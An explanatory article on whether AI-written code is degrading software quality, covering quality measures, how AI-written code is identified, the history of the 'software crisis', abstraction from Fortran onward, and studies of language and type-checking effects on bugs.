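# Is AI making software worse? Abstraction, developer skill and the evidence on LLM-assisted code

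## What counts as software quality, and what counts as AI-written code?

Software quality is how correctly, safely and efficiently a program does its job, and how easily people can change it later. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text, including code, from written requests. Since about 2021 they have taken over a growing share of programming, and programmers disagree about the effect on quality. Critics argue that AI speeds up an existing decline, because people now ship code they neither wrote nor understand. Defenders reply that programmers have moved many times to higher levels of abstraction, meaning notations further removed from the machine's instructions, and that the level does not predict how good the software is. Much of the disagreement depends on which aspect of quality people mean and which code they count as AI-written.

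### Four qualities

The usual vocabulary for software quality comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose 2023 text the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted in *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). The standard divides product quality into nine characteristics: whether the product does what its users need, how efficiently it runs, how reliable, secure and safe it is, how easily people can use it, maintain it and adapt it to new conditions, and how well it works alongside other products. Researchers who study AI-written code mostly work with four of these. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving such code, covers correctness, efficiency, security and maintainability. It leaves out characteristics such as reliability because they can rarely be measured in a single function or project.

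Correct code produces accurate results. Efficient code finishes within the time available and does not waste memory, processor time or energy. Secure code withstands attack and keeps data from unauthorized people. A flaw that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability. Maintainable code is code that developers can change without great effort and without breaking something else. In practice, this means they can find the cause of a fault, predict what a change will affect, and test the result.

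A program can be correct but slow, or fast but insecure. These qualities don't even tend to occur together. In a study of C# programming tasks that Kadam cites, the correlation between correctness and good structure was 0.075, which is close to zero.

In the standard's table of whom each characteristic affects, maintainability is the only one of the nine marked solely for maintenance work. Users do not feel it directly, so a product can become harder to change for years before they notice slow repairs and new faults. Programmers call this technical debt, meaning the extra future work created by shortcuts in writing the code.

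### Measures taken from the code

The usual measure of correctness is a test, which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test covers only the cases its author thought of. When researchers gave HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, the pass rates of language models fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Kadam. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs from real projects, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that did this. The benchmark measures only correctness, and it no longer distinguishes strong models from one another because the best system had reached 97% by September 2026.

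The most direct way to measure security is to run an exploit against the program and see whether it works. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a failed one rules out only that attack. Testers also have to check that the program still does its job, because an attack can fail simply because the feature it targets is missing or broken.

Static analysis takes less effort. A tool checks code for likely faults without running it, by comparing the text with a list of rules. Some rules concern security, and others concern code smells, which are patterns that work but tend to make later changes harder, such as duplication or an overlong function. Researchers can run these tools on thousands of projects, so much of the evidence on AI-written code comes from static analysis. However, the tools' results differ widely. On the same AI-written programs, the scanner Bandit flagged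 between 28% and 46%, while CodeQL flagged between 9.1% and 17%. In another comparison in Kadam's review, CodeQL found 27 of 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand.

The labels on these results can also mislead. SonarQube, a popular analysis product, reports "bugs", "vulnerabilities" and "code smells". *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts as indicators of reliability, security and maintainability respectively. A SonarQube bug is code that matches a rule, and it may never cause a failure. A misunderstanding of what the customer wanted will not match any rule.

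Complexity scores are meant to measure how hard code is to follow. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through the code, and cognitive complexity gives extra weight to decisions nested inside other decisions. In a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, higher cognitive complexity was associated with longer reading times and with readers finding the code harder, but its link to whether they understood the code correctly was mixed. Across 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, complexity scores added little information beyond the functions' size, and they predict later trouble poorly. Some researchers now ask a language model to rate readability instead, but this is not yet much of a substitute. In one test Kadam describes, such ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

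Efficiency can be measured by timing code or by counting the processor instructions it executes. In one set of measurements, the running time of identical code varied by 12% from run to run, while the instruction count varied by 0.03%. Studies that count instructions are therefore more trustworthy on small differences than studies that measure running time.

### Measures taken from a project's history

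Other measures come from what happens to code after it is written. Most projects keep their code in a repository, which records every saved set of changes (a commit) with its author, date and a short message. Developers usually propose changes to the shared code in a pull request. Automated tests run on it, and one or more colleagues read it and ask for corrections, a step called code review. When they approve, someone merges the change into the project. If it then causes trouble, the team can revert it with a new commit that undoes it.

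Reverts are easy to count, but the count misses many faults because developers often fix a fault with a further change instead of reverting the original. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. The AI tool GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the program ran. The fault stayed in the project for over three weeks, until a maintainer added the missing definition, so a count of reverts would not include it.

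Churn, the share of new lines that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding them, would capture some repairs of this kind, but it would also capture rewrites by a team that changed its mind about a feature or works in quick drafts. Incidents, meaning failures in software that people are using, are the measure closest to what the public cares about. They are also the hardest to trace to particular code, because companies publish few of them and a faulty line may be only one of several causes of an outage. According to the standard, software does not wear out, so its failures come from faults in requirements, design or code, or from a change in its surroundings.

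### A worked example

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a model for a function that works out the total of an order with 20% tax and saves it as an invoice. The model returns ten lines of Python:

```python
def save_invoice(customer, items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item["price"] * item["quantity"]
    total = round(total * 1.2, 2)
    try:
        subprocess.run(f"echo {total} > invoices/{customer}.txt", shell=True, check=True)
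    except Exception:
        pass
    return total
```

The developer tests the function with a customer named Ada who buys two items at 10 each. The function returns 24.0, a file with that number appears in the folder, and the test passes, but three things are still wrong.

The lines from `try` to `pass` discard every error, a habit that has become more common in real projects since AI tools arrived. If the invoice folder is missing, the function returns the total as though it had saved the invoice. If the shop already has a function elsewhere that does the same calculation, someone will have to remember to update both when the tax rate changes. The function also pastes the customer's name into an operating system command, so a customer who signs up as `x; rm -r invoices #` deletes the folder. Liu and colleagues found the same risky setting, `shell=True`, in code that Copilot had added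 to the hysteria2 project; a later commit removed it.

| Measure | Discarded error | Repeated calculation | Unsafe name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of normal use | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Test with the folder missing | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Exploit with a hostile name | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Static analysis with suitable rules | Catches it | Catches close copies only | Catches it |
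| Complexity score | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Churn and reverts | Only after a repair | Only after a repair | Only after a repair |
| Incident reports | When an invoice is missing | When two totals disagree | After an attack |

The cyclomatic complexity is 3 (one basic path, plus one each for the loop and the `except` branch), far below the limit of 10 that many teams set. Starting a system command to write one line is also wasteful, though a small shop would never notice. The repeated calculation is the hardest fault for any tool to detect, because it shows only when the function is compared with the rest of the project. If the model has written the calculation differently from the existing function, a tool that looks for matching text will probably miss it, though a reviewer who knows the project would spot it.

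### Completion, chat and agents

Programmers use language models in three main ways. With line completion, the tool proposes the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. GitHub released Copilot in this form as a technical preview in June 2021, and a 2022 study that Marchezan and colleagues cite found that programmers accepted about a quarter of its suggestions unchanged. Chat became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer describes a problem, reads the answer, and copies what is useful into the project. A coding agent reads the project, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done, often ending with a complete pull request.

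With a coding agent, a person chooses the task instead of each line of code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 with Claude Code, a coding agent built on the company's model Claude. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

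AI-assisted development covers all three ways of working. AI-written code is code generated by a language model, even if a person later edited or reviewed it. Vibe coding is the narrower practice of accepting a model's code without reading it. It includes a beginner pasting in an unread answer from a chat window, but not an engineer who has an agent write everything and then reads each line before merging. Critics who say that people no longer understand what they ship are describing vibe coding, and statistics on AI-written code do not measure how common it is.

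### How much code AI writes

The highest published shares of AI-written code come from Anthropic. *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a single-digit percentage of the company's code when Claude Code launched in February 2025, and more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026. According to Anthropic's amended stock-market prospectus, covered in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The prospectus also states that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

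Anthropic sells the tool and its staff know it better than anyone, so its numbers are at the upper end rather than typical. They also measure the volume of code, and 45 times as much code does not necessarily mean 45 times as much useful software. The figures for other large companies are older. According to Liu and colleagues, Google and Microsoft both said in 2025 that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code. GitHub, the main public host for software projects, counted over 1.1 million public repositories that used AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's share rose steeply over the following year, so the 2025 figures are probably well out of date.

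Within a few weeks, Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines to Anthropic's public repository for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Liu and colleagues doubt that people thoroughly review all AI-written code when there is this much of it.

### How researchers identify AI-written code

Researchers have to identify AI-written code before they can compare it with other code, but the text of a function doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it. The most precise method relies on labels in a project's history. Liu and colleagues searched public GitHub projects for four kinds of label: account names such as that of Copilot's agent, email addresses such as Anthropic's no-reply address, author names such as "Cursor Agent", and lines in the commit message that credit an AI tool as co-author. They found 29 tools that leave these labels. Their final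 dataset contains about 302,600 commits by five of these tools, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub.

Labels miss most of the older forms of AI assistance, because accepted completions and answers copied from a chat go into the history under the programmer's own name. A programmer can also remove an agent's credit line before committing. Marchezan and colleagues call the years between ChatGPT's release and the first trace of an agent in a project "potentially LLM-assisted", because they cannot tell from the history whether a model helped with any particular change.

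Other studies look for configuration files, such as `.cursorrules` or a `.claude` folder, which contain a project's instructions for a coding tool. These files show when a team adopted a tool, which is useful for before-and-after comparisons, but they do not show which commits the tool wrote. This method also misses projects whose developers keep their settings on their own machines or use a tool that needs no file. Tool logs, the vendor's own records of sessions and accepted suggestions, are the most detailed source, but they cover only that vendor's products and leave out any use of a rival's chat window. Outside researchers can rarely check them.

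All three methods therefore undercount AI-written code, and studies treat the unlabelled AI-written code as human-written. If it resembles the labelled kind, studies will underestimate any real difference in quality between AI-written and human-written code, whichever is better. The labelled code is also unrepresentative, because it comes mostly from agents, in public and fairly popular projects, from people who leave the credit line in. Results from it are weaker evidence about the private code of a bank or a hospital, where a fault may do far more harm.

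## Was software getting worse before AI wrote it?

Critics who say that AI accelerates a decline in software quality assume that quality was already declining. Programmers have complained about the state of software for almost sixty years. Some of the best-known complaints are about programs being too big or too slow, and others are about bugs or security. The evidence for each is very different.

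### The complaint since 1968

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty people from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany, to discuss why large programs were so hard to build. Popular histories trace the phrase "software crisis" to this meeting. The conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), recorded a wide range of opinion. Participants David and Fraser wrote of "a widening gap between ambitions and achievements", and Opler expected errors to grow exponentially as systems grew. Buxton replied to the pessimists that 99% of computers worked tolerably well. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" because payroll programs and sorting routines were fine and only large systems were in trouble.

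The gap was between what people had hoped for and what they got, which is different from a fall in quality. One participant, McClure, gave the example of a new computer, the SDS Sigma 7, whose buyers complained loudly about its operating system. The system was substantially better than an older one that IBM's customers had used quite happily for years, but the manufacturer had promised much more.

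Historians have since questioned how much the conference shows about software in general. Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, found that 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to the programming language Algol or to languages inspired by it, and that nobody responsible for ordinary business programming attended. In his account, the phrase "software crisis" spread mainly through a 1972 lecture by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Hellige (2006) calls the description of the crisis greatly exaggerated. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Brian Randell, who co-edited the conference report, judged that the packaged software industry, which did not exist in 1968, had been very successful, but that some large custom-built systems still had the old problems.

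Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the language Pascal, argued in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that programs were growing much faster than their usefulness. He blamed vendors who added almost any feature customers asked for, and deadlines that left no time to simplify a design.

The game designer Jonathan Blow went further in a May 2019 talk, published as *Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization* (2021). He said that software was in decline and that faster hardware was hiding it. For a few days he had written down every obvious fault he met. Gmail squeezed his reply into a column three characters wide, a visa website kept rejecting his phone number whatever he typed, and Photoshop could not open a new document. He also said that sellers no longer advertised "five nines", or systems that work 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. He thought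 software was declining because engineers fail to pass on what they know and because each step up in abstraction leaves programmers less able to work at the level below. Wirth had wanted more abstraction, provided that the language enforced it strictly, so the two critics disagree about the cause.

The most recent of these complaints is Jake Voytko's essay *Why are we getting worse at software engineering?* (2026), on the blog bitlog. Voytko writes that companies are "obviously shipping user-visible bugs at an accelerating rate", not counting unwanted AI features or services that can't handle AI-driven demand. However, he was writing in May 2026, when models already wrote a large share of new code, so his observations cannot show that software was getting worse before then. Blow's 2019 list predates AI-written code and is good evidence that software was buggy at the time, but he has no similar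 list from 1999 to compare it with, so it is poor evidence that software had become buggier.

### Larger and slower

Software has clearly grown in size. According to Wirth, a text editor around 1970 fitted into 8 kilobytes of memory and a compiler into 32 kilobytes. By 1995, program editors needed about 100 times as much, and he thought such software was usable only because hardware had become a thousand times faster. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024) criticizes 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that rely on 1,600 pieces of other people's code.

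Speed is harder to compare over decades because users now ask computers to do different things, but typing a character has hardly changed. In 2017, the programmer Dan Luu reported his measurements of the delay between pressing a key and seeing the character on the screen. It was about 30 milliseconds on an Apple IIe from 1983 and roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds on most computers of the 2010s. Keyboards and displays cause part of that delay, but processors had become thousands of times faster in the meantime.

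Some of the extra size is avoidable. Between 1986 and 1989, Wirth and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, an operating system whose core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. But the basic system displayed only text, without the pictures and icons that Wirth considered "cute but not essential". Most computer users would disagree with him. Software has become less efficient for the same job, but many people willingly used more memory, which kept getting cheaper, to get the new features.

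### Buggier

The traditional measure of bugginess is defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code. An early study by Akiyama, quoted in *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015), found 23. A survey of 57 studies published between 1992 and 2010, cited in *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026), found an average of 5.9 for Java projects. These numbers are not comparable, so the fourfold drop does not show that software improved. The survey does not always make clear whether the faults were found during testing or after release. In the project that *Algorithm-driven Development* describes, the density was 4.90 in testing and 0.089 after release, a factor of 55. Researchers also disagree about which lines to count, with some dividing all the faults ever found by the size of the latest version and others dividing by the number of lines changed.

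A better approach is to apply one method to the same software over many years. In *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019), Hopkins and Hatton studied 30 years of faults in a library of mathematical routines, and they remark that such an opportunity comes up only very occasionally.

In 2001 researchers used static analysis to search the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for certain kinds of fault. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) repeated the search on versions released between 2003 and 2011. The kernel more than doubled in size over those years, but faults per line fell. A later analysis, published by the computing association USENIX (2018), covered two kinds of mistake in handling null pointers, which are references that lead nowhere. Both became steadily less common between version 3.0, released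 in 2011, and version 3.19, released in 2015.

Ordinary applications show a similar pattern. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2019), in *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution*, ran one analysis tool over the history of 54 Java projects from 2001 to 2017. The total number of warnings kept rising, while the number per line fell. Most of the large changes concerned style, such as brace placement, so this is weaker evidence about bugs than the Linux studies are. The Linux results may also overstate the kernel's improvement, because the 2001 study prompted many efforts to clean up the faults it had counted.

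These results are also compatible with Blow's experience. If the fault rate per line falls by a third while the amount of code doubles, the total number of faults rises by a third. Someone who now depends on software to adjust the heating, apply for a visa and watch a match will encounter more bugs than someone who used a computer only at work, even if each program is better written.

The best repeated test of whether programs actually fail is less encouraging. In 1988 Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin began feeding random characters to standard Unix command-line programs and counting those that crashed or hung, a method now known as fuzz testing. In the first study, between 25% and 33% of the programs crashed on each system. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the test and got these results:

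| System | Programs tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74 | 9 (12%) |
| MacOS | 76 | 12 (16%) |
| FreeBSD | 78 | 15 (19%) |

These rates are far below those of the first study but somewhat higher than those the group found between 1995 and 2006. The increase is not firm evidence that the utilities had become less reliable, because the list of programs had changed and, with only nine failures on Linux, two or three more or fewer would move the rate by several percentage points. Still, the results show no clear improvement after the 1990s. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), It Will Never Work in Theory's commentary on the study, points out that some kinds of error, such as division by zero, had vanished. Others were as common as ever, and failures from unchecked error codes had become noticeably more frequent. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated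 Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) tested the latest versions of ten human-written Linux utilities and again found failures.

Surveys of data-center outages are little help in judging whether software was getting worse. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, the share of operators reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 78% in 2020 to 60% in 2022. But power failures are the leading cause of serious outages in these surveys, and a bug can make a website unusable while its data center runs normally.

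Nobody has suggested that AI-written code was involved in the largest software failure of recent years. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for a program that runs deep inside Windows. The new file referred to 21 fields of data, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing field without checking whether it existed, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled operations, and one common estimate of the damage is over $10 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within about an hour and a half, but many machines could not restart until somebody repaired them by hand.

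Reading beyond the end of a list is an old mistake, and it was the largest category of failure in Miller's first fuzz study. The company had tested the update, but its tests never exercised the 21st field, and it sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. One case can't show whether software was getting better or worse, but it does mean that a huge failure, including any of the outages of 2026, is not in itself a sign that AI wrote the code.

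### Less secure

The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities has risen steeply. The CVE list, the main international catalog, grew by about 6,400 entries in 2016, about 14,700 in 2017 and about 25,000 in 2022. The count more than doubled between 2016 and 2017 because the organization that runs the list had made flaws easier to report and let many more companies assign CVE numbers, not because software had become twice as dangerous. There was also more software, and more people were paid to examine it. For the same reasons, the much steeper rise in 2026 may not mean that software got worse.

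Trautsch and colleagues cite two studies that avoid the reporting problem by running security-analysis tools on the code itself. One followed three open-source projects through their history, and the other compared 116 projects in 2012 and 2017. In both, the number of security warnings per line stayed about the same. This is only rough evidence, because the tools miss many real vulnerabilities and raise false alarms, but it does not suggest that people were writing less secure code.

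A constant density of flaws is still a problem if programs keep growing, because an attacker may need only one flaw, and twice as much code contains about twice as many. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software* makes this argument, blaming the dire state of security on both the quality and the amount of code. This is probably the older complaint most relevant to AI, which makes code much easier to produce.

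### What "accelerates" would mean

Suppose that a company records a measure of poor quality, y, every quarter, and starts using AI tools at time T. A standard way to look for an effect is an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the data before T and another to the data after it:

y = a + bt + c(post) + d(t − T)(post)

Here t is the number of quarters since the records began, and "post" is 0 before the tools arrive and 1 afterwards. The other letters are numbers estimated from the data:

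- a is the level of y at the start.
- b is the change in y per quarter before the tools. If quality is already declining, b is positive.
- c is a sudden jump when the tools arrive, which then stays the same size.
- d is the change in the slope. After the tools arrive, y changes by b + d per quarter.

AI accelerated a decline only if both b and d are positive. If only c is positive, AI made software worse once, without speeding up a decline. If b is zero or negative and b + d is positive, AI started a decline.

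A simple before-and-after comparison cannot tell these cases apart. The invented example below shows the faults reported each quarter per 1,000 customers at three companies. All three have the same history and adopt AI after the fourth quarter (T = 4, with the first quarter as t = 0). There is no sudden jump, so c is 0.

| Effect of AI | Four quarters before | Four quarters after | Rise in average | b | d |
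|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the decline | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 28, 29, 30, 31 | 28% | 2 | −1 |
| None | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 28, 30, 32, 34 | 35% | 2 | 0 |
| Accelerates the decline | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 28, 31, 34, 37 | 41% | 2 | 1 |

AI halved the rate of decline at the first company and had no effect at the second, but someone who compared only the averages would conclude that it had done serious damage at all three.

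Real data are messier. The method needs a reasonably long record from before the tools, and few measures of code quality have one. The yearly figures from GitClear, a company that analyzes code histories, begin in 2020, only a year before GitHub released Copilot as a preview. AI tools also arrived gradually, so there is no single T for the whole industry. Other things changed at about the same time, including mass layoffs at technology companies in 2022 and 2023, and their effects would appear in the equation as effects of AI. Comparing teams that adopted the tools with similar teams that did not helps with this. Also, if faults were already growing exponentially, as Opler feared in 1968, a straight line fitted to the early years would make d positive even if AI had no effect.

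The choice of y matters just as much. b was clearly positive for program size long before AI. It was negative for faults per line in the Linux kernel, close to zero for security warnings per line, and has been uncertain since the 1990s for crashes under random input. "AI accelerates the decline" is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about bloat, and perhaps about the total number of faults that people encounter. But the long-run evidence gives little sign that the quality of each line of code was declining before AI.

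## Does a higher level of abstraction lower quality?

Jonathan Blow blamed abstraction for part of software's decline, while defenders of AI-written code draw the opposite lesson from the same history. That history predates language models, and there is decent evidence on some of it.

### From machine code to Fortran

A processor runs machine code, a series of numbers that stand for simple operations and the memory locations they use. Early programmers entered programs by plugging in wires or flipping switches. Later they wrote assembly language, which gives each operation a short name. To add two numbers on the IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, an assembly programmer wrote:

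```
CLA A
FAD B
STO X
```

These instructions load A, add B and store the result in X. In Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, the same step is `X = A + B`, and a compiler translates it into machine code.

John Backus, who led the Fortran team, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that in 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine code or assembly and doubted that a machine could write efficient programs. They had good reasons. Existing "automatic programming" systems slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, and some promoters had claimed that their clumsy, exception-filled systems had an almost human understanding of what users needed. Older computers had partly hidden the inefficiency because they spent most of their time on slow arithmetic routines anyway. The IBM 704, for which Fortran was developed, did that arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster,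 so inefficiency would be more noticeable. Backus believed that programmers might well reject Fortran if its output ran only half as fast as hand-written code, and his team put most of its effort into the compiler rather than the language.

In a history of early compilers, Vivek Haldar describes two other objections. Programmers used to controlling every instruction did not trust code they had not written. Some people also feared that easier programming would make programmers obsolete, but demand for them grew.

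*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes a programmer who, after a one-day course, wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The output was wrong, but he traced the mistake to one of his own statements without inspecting the computer's memory, and the corrected program worked. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have made the program noticeably faster. The team chose this example itself and acknowledged that a single case is seldom a good measure.

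The skeptics were partly right. According to a 1965 briefing at the computer maker Honeywell, which Haldar cites, a highly skilled assembly programmer could still beat the compiler for COBOL, the main business language, but it was an open question how many such people an average site could find or even needed. Early compilers also had bugs. According to *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* (Loukides, 2024), assembly remained the "court of last resort" when a program misbehaved. Very few programmers need it now, because unexpected behavior is much more likely to come from misunderstanding the language than from a compiler bug.

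The fear about speed proved mostly wrong, and the fear about control was reasonable until compilers became reliable. But most of this evidence concerns speed and labor, so it gives little basis for judging whether programs became more correct.

### Accidental and essential complexity

The best-known account of what abstraction can and cannot do is "No Silver Bullet", a 1986 essay by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Brooks divided the difficulty of software into accidental and essential complexity. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, as when programmers have to track memory locations by hand. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, including what the program should do, how its parts fit together, and the special cases that its users and their institutions require.

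High-level languages remove accidental complexity. Brooks credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, and with gains in reliability, but he argued that such gains eventually run out. If a share *a* of all the work is accidental, removing that share makes programmers 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. A tenfold gain would require *a* to be 0.9, and Brooks thought that by 1986 it was lower than that. If *a* was 0.5, a tool that removed all the accidental work would only double productivity.

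The same reasoning applies to faults. If a shop should charge tax on delivery and the programmer thinks it shouldn't, the total will be wrong whether the program is written in assembly or Python. Brooks thought most serious faults were of this kind. He wrote that programmers still made syntax errors, but that these were "fuzz compared with the conceptual errors in most systems". If he was right, even a large step up in abstraction should have only a modest effect on the total number of bugs.

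### Leaky abstractions

Abstraction can also create problems. In 2002, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that every non-trivial abstraction is leaky to some degree, which he called the "law of leaky abstractions". A leaky abstraction hides detail until something goes wrong, and then its user has to understand the hidden detail.

A common case involves databases. Many web applications use a layer that presents the rows of a database as ordinary objects, so that programmers rarely have to write queries in SQL, the database's own language. Suppose an online shop has a page that lists 1,000 orders with the name of each customer. In Django, a popular framework for Python, the code might be:

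```python
for order in Order.objects.all():
    print(order.number, order.customer.name)
```

The first line sends one query, which fetches all the orders but not their customers, because those are in a different table. Each time the second line reads `order.customer`, the layer automatically sends another query to look up that customer, so the page needs 1,001 queries. If each takes 2 milliseconds, the user waits about two seconds.

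The code is correct and easy to read, and a test with five orders would send six queries and finish in 12 milliseconds, so the developer may not notice a problem until the shop has grown. Replacing `all()` with `select_related("customer")` fixes it by making the layer fetch orders and customers together in one query. The change takes a few seconds to type, but only someone who knows that the layer is sending queries would think of it.

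Fortran was a leaky abstraction too, because its compiler produced fast code when programmers wrote their loops with the DO statement but could produce slower code when they didn't. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". His point is the best support for Blow's side of the argument, because a leak does the most harm on a team where nobody understands the layer below. But that doesn't mean the team would have done better without the layer, since people who write every query by hand also make mistakes.

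### Languages and defects on GitHub

If abstraction by itself raised or lowered quality, comparing programming languages should show the effect. Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) made the best-known comparison in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*. They studied the most popular GitHub projects in each of 17 languages, a total of 729 projects with about 1.6 million commits by 29,000 developers. They counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error".

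They then estimated how many bug fixes a project would have, given its language, its age and size, and its numbers of commits and developers. In their model each language has a coefficient β, and a project in that language has e^β times as many bug fixes as a similar project in an average language. For C++, β was 0.23, so where the average project had four bug fixes, a C++ project would have about five. The table converts some of their coefficients into ratios, with 1 as the average:

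| Language | All bug fixes | Fixes of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1.16 | 6.11 |
| C++ | 1.26 | 3.13 |
| Java | 0.99 | 1.80 |
| Python | 1.11 | 0.64 |
| Ruby | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Haskell | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The number of bug fixes in the first column does not follow the level of abstraction. Python is much further from the machine than C and somewhat further than Java, yet it had nearly as many bug fixes as C and more than Java. But in the second column, C had more than nine times as many memory fixes as Python. Programmers reserve and release memory themselves in C and C++, while the other four languages do it for them. Memory errors made up only about 5% of all bug fixes, so this difference hardly affects the total.

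Programs with automatic memory management can leak memory too, as Java's 1.80 illustrates. Java frees an object only when nothing in the program refers to it, so a forgotten reference can keep useless data in memory indefinitely. Such leaks accounted for 29% of Java's memory errors.

Eleven of the 17 languages differed from the average by a statistically significant amount, but Ray and colleagues stressed that the effects were small. Language explained less than 1% of the variation in their model. That figure is a little misleading, because the number of commits explained about 96%, and projects with more commits naturally have more bug fixes. Language explained about 16% of the rest, more than a project's age, size and number of developers combined.

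Many readers ignored the caution and took the study as proof that some languages are better. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, then obtained the data, repeated the main analysis and found serious errors. The earliest "TypeScript" commit dated from 2003, years before that language existed, because files of translated text also use the `.ts` ending. The data included 18 variants of the Bitcoin software, which shared many commits. Ten professional developers examined 400 commits and judged that 36% of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes. One commit, with the message "Add lazyness to infix operators", was counted as a bug fix because "infix" contains "fix".

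Only four of the eleven associations remained after the corrections. C++ had about 17% more bug fixes than average, while Clojure had 14% fewer, Haskell 11% fewer and Ruby 8% fewer. Even between C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, the difference mattered little in practice because the model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for individual projects overlapped so much.

The original researchers disagreed. Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, pointed out that seven of the nine associations in their corrected 2017 version survive under a less strict statistical test. They also rechecked 12 of the commits that Berger's team had called mislabeled and concluded that 10 were bug fixes. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019), in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, answered that the four surviving languages have no obvious feature in common. Haskell checks types before the program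 runs, Clojure does not, and Ruby belongs to a different family from both. In two projects they examined, only 5% of the bugs had anything to do with the language.

The two groups disagree less than their tone suggests. Ray's group agreed that the effects are small and may not exist. In *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021) analyzed the same data with different statistics and concluded that, at least in these data, there is no simple answer to which languages are more fault-prone.

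Languages may still make a difference, because random labeling errors push every ratio toward 1 and can hide a real effect. Berger's team also could not repeat the analysis of memory errors, because the code was missing and the counts did not match the published ones, so the second column of the table needs support from other evidence. But if a higher level of abstraction had a large effect on the total number of bugs, in either direction, some sign of it should have remained.

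### What a type checker catches

One weakness of comparing projects is that different people wrote them. *To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) avoids this problem by keeping the code the same and changing only the type checking. It studies JavaScript, the main language of web pages.

JavaScript does not check the types of values, such as numbers or text, before a program runs. If a programmer adds the number 3 to the text "0", JavaScript joins them into "30" without reporting an error. Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow let programmers declare that a function accepts only numbers, and report an error when another part of the program passes it text.

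The researchers randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added type declarations by hand, and ran the TypeScript and Flow type checkers on it. Each checker reported 60 of the bugs, or 15%, and most were the same ones.

Of the bugs that neither tool detected, 78% (about two-thirds of the whole sample) were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do. This is consistent with Brooks's argument.

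During the study, Microsoft released TypeScript 2.0, which could also check for missing values. This one change raised the number of detected bugs from 38 to 60, even though the language was no more abstract than before.

The 15% figure probably understates the benefit of type checking, because it excludes mistakes that a checker catches while the programmer is still writing the code. But the researchers had already read the fix, so they knew where to declare types. A team would get the same result only if it declared types thoroughly and acted on every error.

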